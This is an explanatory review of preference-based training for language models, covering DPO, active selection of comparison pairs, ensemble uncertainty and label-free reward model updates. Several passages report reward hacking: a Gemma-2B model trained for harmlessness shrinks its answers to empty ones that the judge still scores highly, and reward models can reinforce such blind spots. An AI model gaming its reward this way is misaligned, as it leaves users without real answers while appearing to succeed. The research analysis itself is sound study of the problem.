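A model's label is only a rough substitute for a person's. The 235-billion-parameter judge model in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time on a standard set of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people are not fully consistent on such comparisons either.

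### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on a property of the penalised objective above. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

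$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts the label from the policy's own probabilities:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

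DPO adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the labels. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the first answer has become twice as likely as it was at the start and the second answer half as likely. Then $\Delta$ is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first answer is 53%. For a prediction of 73%, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's would have to grow by a factor of 22,000, or about 5% per word in answers of 200 words.

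DPO keeps the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the constraint that holds the policy close to the starting model. It drops the reward model, which removes the need to refit it and the problem of outdated scores. But the policy then learns only from labelled answers, because there is no reward model to score the rest.

DPO can use a fixed dataset or run in rounds. In the version tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, each round has four steps:

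1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A selection rule, or chance, picks the pairs to compare.
3. A judge labels them.
4. The program updates the model with the DPO loss.

The reference model stays fixed throughout. Comparisons are collected online, but there is no ensemble of reward models whose disagreement could guide the choice of pairs. A selection rule therefore has to use the language model's own probabilities or a separate model trained for the purpose.

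### Choosing among one model's answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random querying with a selection rule called active preference learning. This rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that they vary the most. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

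The experiments used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Training lasted 625 steps with batches of 64, and both methods had the same number of labels. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each result is an average of three runs and gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its own starting point. These are the results with GPT-5 and its smaller versions as judges:

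| Goal | Judge | Model | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

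Random querying won all six. It had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of goal, judge and model. Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take 181 seconds instead of 9.

A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one run, Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness using a safety reward model called Beaver. Its answers averaged 206 characters at the start and 59 after 200 steps, and were empty from step 500 onwards, but its win rate was still above 70%. This is a clear case of reward exploitation, since an empty answer is harmless. Collecting labels throughout training did not prevent it because the judge itself rated the empty answers highly.

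The paper suggests that selection might protect fragile models from such collapses. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from DeBERTa's labels, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 12.4 points with random querying but only 0.4 with selection. But when Llama-3.2-3B learned instruction-following from DeBERTa's labels, its score fell by 9.4 points with selection and rose by 1.1 with random querying. With three runs per result, one collapse can produce a difference this large, so the evidence for protection is weak.

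The study tests only one selection rule, and does not test ensemble disagreement or mutual information. The rule is unusual because a large gap in implicit reward means that the model already predicts the label confidently. The paper also leaves open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Choosing among thirty models' answers

Melikidze and colleagues reached a much more favourable result by using a wider range of answers. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families each wrote an answer. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the answers ranged from excellent to useless. A program picked two of them, the judge scored both, and the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one.

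To estimate uncertainty with little extra compute, the program froze a 4-billion-parameter reward model and trained 20 small networks on top of it. The average of their predictions was an answer's predicted reward, and the spread gave upper and lower bounds. The program updated the networks after every 64 prompts.

After the loop had processed about 60,000 prompts, Melikidze and colleagues used the finished dataset to train a new reward model and, by DPO, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much each selection rule raised the language model's average score on four benchmarks, from 0.506, and the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, from 0.290. The last column gives the judge's average scores, out of five, for the preferred and rejected answers.

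| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model | Preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 / 3.6 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.7 / 3.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 / 1.6 |
| Large and small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
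| Two possible winners (DTS) | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| Safest winner and closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Possible best and possible worst (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 / 2.0 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 / 2.1 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, two new rules from this study, are designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule than with 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that selection can match other methods with one-sixth of the labels. DRTS also beat random querying on three other sets of prompts, with gains of 0.088 to 0.107, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random querying.

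The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each rule that uses the uncertainty estimates and kept the one with the best benchmark results, whereas random querying had no settings to tune. When they repeated the process with five random seeds, the language model's average gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the 0.046 for random pairs. The reward model's gains fell to 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs, though part of that drop may come from using settings tuned for the language model.

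The advantage also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the language model gained 0.181 from DRTS pairs and 0.166 from random pairs. Results with SimPO varied by about 0.015 between runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. In Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, InfoMax, the rule closest to pure uncertainty sampling, also produced a worse language model than random querying did. It mostly selected answers from small, erratic models, because the quality of those answers was hardest to predict. The rules that succeeded found both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

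Such pairs are easy to find among 30 very different models but scarce among several answers from one model. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by changing the pool and running DRTS again:

| Models writing the answers | Language model's gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the pool included only the largest models' answers. That pool resembles a strong model's own answers, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Melikidze and colleagues did not report results for random querying with the smaller pools, so the comparison is incomplete. Random pairs of good answers may also have become less useful, in which case DRTS could still have had an advantage.

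The active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selected for large gaps, but measured them with the policy's implicit reward. Melikidze and colleagues instead used a reward model that had already learned from many comparisons, and updated it as labels arrived. Selecting for large gaps may help only if the pool contains real ones and the program can detect them.

This kind of selection saves labels for a different reason from the one that motivates mutual information. Labelling a comparison between an excellent answer and a useless one teaches the reward model little, but it helps DPO because it gives the language model a clear example of what to write and what to avoid. For instance, the Qwen baseline used no labels, on the assumption that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the largest gain for the language model but was the worst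 way to train a reward model, which has to rank many kinds of answer.

The savings are also measured in labels, not total cost. Writing the 30 answers for the UltraFeedback prompts took about 600 hours of processor time, judging all of them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. In practice, the judge would score only the selected answers. The extra writing may cost more than the saved labels if the judge is another language model, but it is much more likely to save money overall if the judge is a medical specialist.

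### Exploring where the reward model is unsure

Other research uses uncertainty to search for better answers while the labels are being collected. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) applied double Thompson sampling (DTS in the table above) to training reward models. The rule draws a plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest score, then redraws the scores until a different answer scores highest.

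Suppose answer A is plausibly worth 4 to 6 points, B 3.5 to 5.5, and C 0 to 1. DTS will compare A with B, because only those two could be the best. It will still occasionally pick an answer with a low average but a wide range. DRTS would instead compare A or B with C.

DTS suits a loop meant to find the best answer or to avoid showing users poor ones. Melikidze and colleagues instead used it to build a dataset for a separate model, and it did worse than random querying. Both answers tended to be good, with average scores of 4.9 and 4.6, so DPO learned little from comparing them. Their result is a reason for caution about reusing such data, but weaker evidence about how well DTS works in an online loop.

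Melikidze and colleagues list several successors. Some use uncertainty to choose training data, and others choose comparisons by how much information they are expected to provide. A method by Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead discourages exploration by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the reward model is unsure. The two approaches fit different stages, because an uncertain answer is worth trying if someone will soon label it, but once labelling has ended, a high and uncertain score is more likely to be an error that nobody will correct.

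All of these methods need uncertainty estimates that track real errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which selection by ensemble disagreement did not beat random querying for language reward models, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. It offers an explanation based on errors that the models share. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error and their expected disagreement are

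$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, averaging the scores leaves 84% of a single model's error variance, while disagreement between the models captures only 16%. Adding more models can't reduce the remaining variance below 80%. The paper proves that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so finding one requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement. Reward models built on the same pre-trained network are likely to have highly correlated errors.

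### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two methods from 2026 adapt the reward model to the changing policy without collecting new labels. R2M, by Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. A small attention module selects the relevant parts and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the text. The hidden states have little weight at first and more as training proceeds.

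After each policy update, R2M refits this module and the final scoring layer, leaving the large network frozen. It makes its own labels by treating the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt as better than the lowest-scoring one. Answers to the same prompt become more alike as training goes on, so an extra term in the loss spreads their scores further apart.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. With Llama-3-8B, the win rate corrected for answer length was 28.4% with a frozen reward model and 34.5% with R2M. Refitting the scoring layer without hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states seemed to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

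Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a different way for the reward model to label the policy's answers. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers scoring above this average become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. SAVE leaves out answers close to the average early in training and includes more of them later. If the average is 2.0 and three answers score 3.5, 2.1 and 0.4, SAVE would at first use only the answers that scored 3.5 and 0.4.

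SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on a fixed set of comparisons raised it to 76.4%. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy, accuracy rose to 76.5%, so most of the gain depended on answers from a policy that kept improving. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original.

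Wang and colleagues also tested R2M and found smaller gains than Huang and colleagues did. With Qwen2.5-3B, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the original paper, and lowered the uncorrected rate. The two tests used the same policy model and learning algorithm, but Wang and colleagues compared the answers with those of a much stronger reference model. They also found almost no benefit from training a reward model on the answers it scored highest and lowest, as R2M does, but without the hidden states. They argue that this forces a gap between the scores of two answers even when both are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

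Neither method learns anything new about what people want. If the reward model overrates empty answers, an empty answer will get the top score and become a positive example, and the update will raise its score again. The methods can sharpen distinctions that the reward model already gets roughly right, but they can't correct the blind spots that lead to alignment collapse. Correcting those still requires labels from a person, or from a judge that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.
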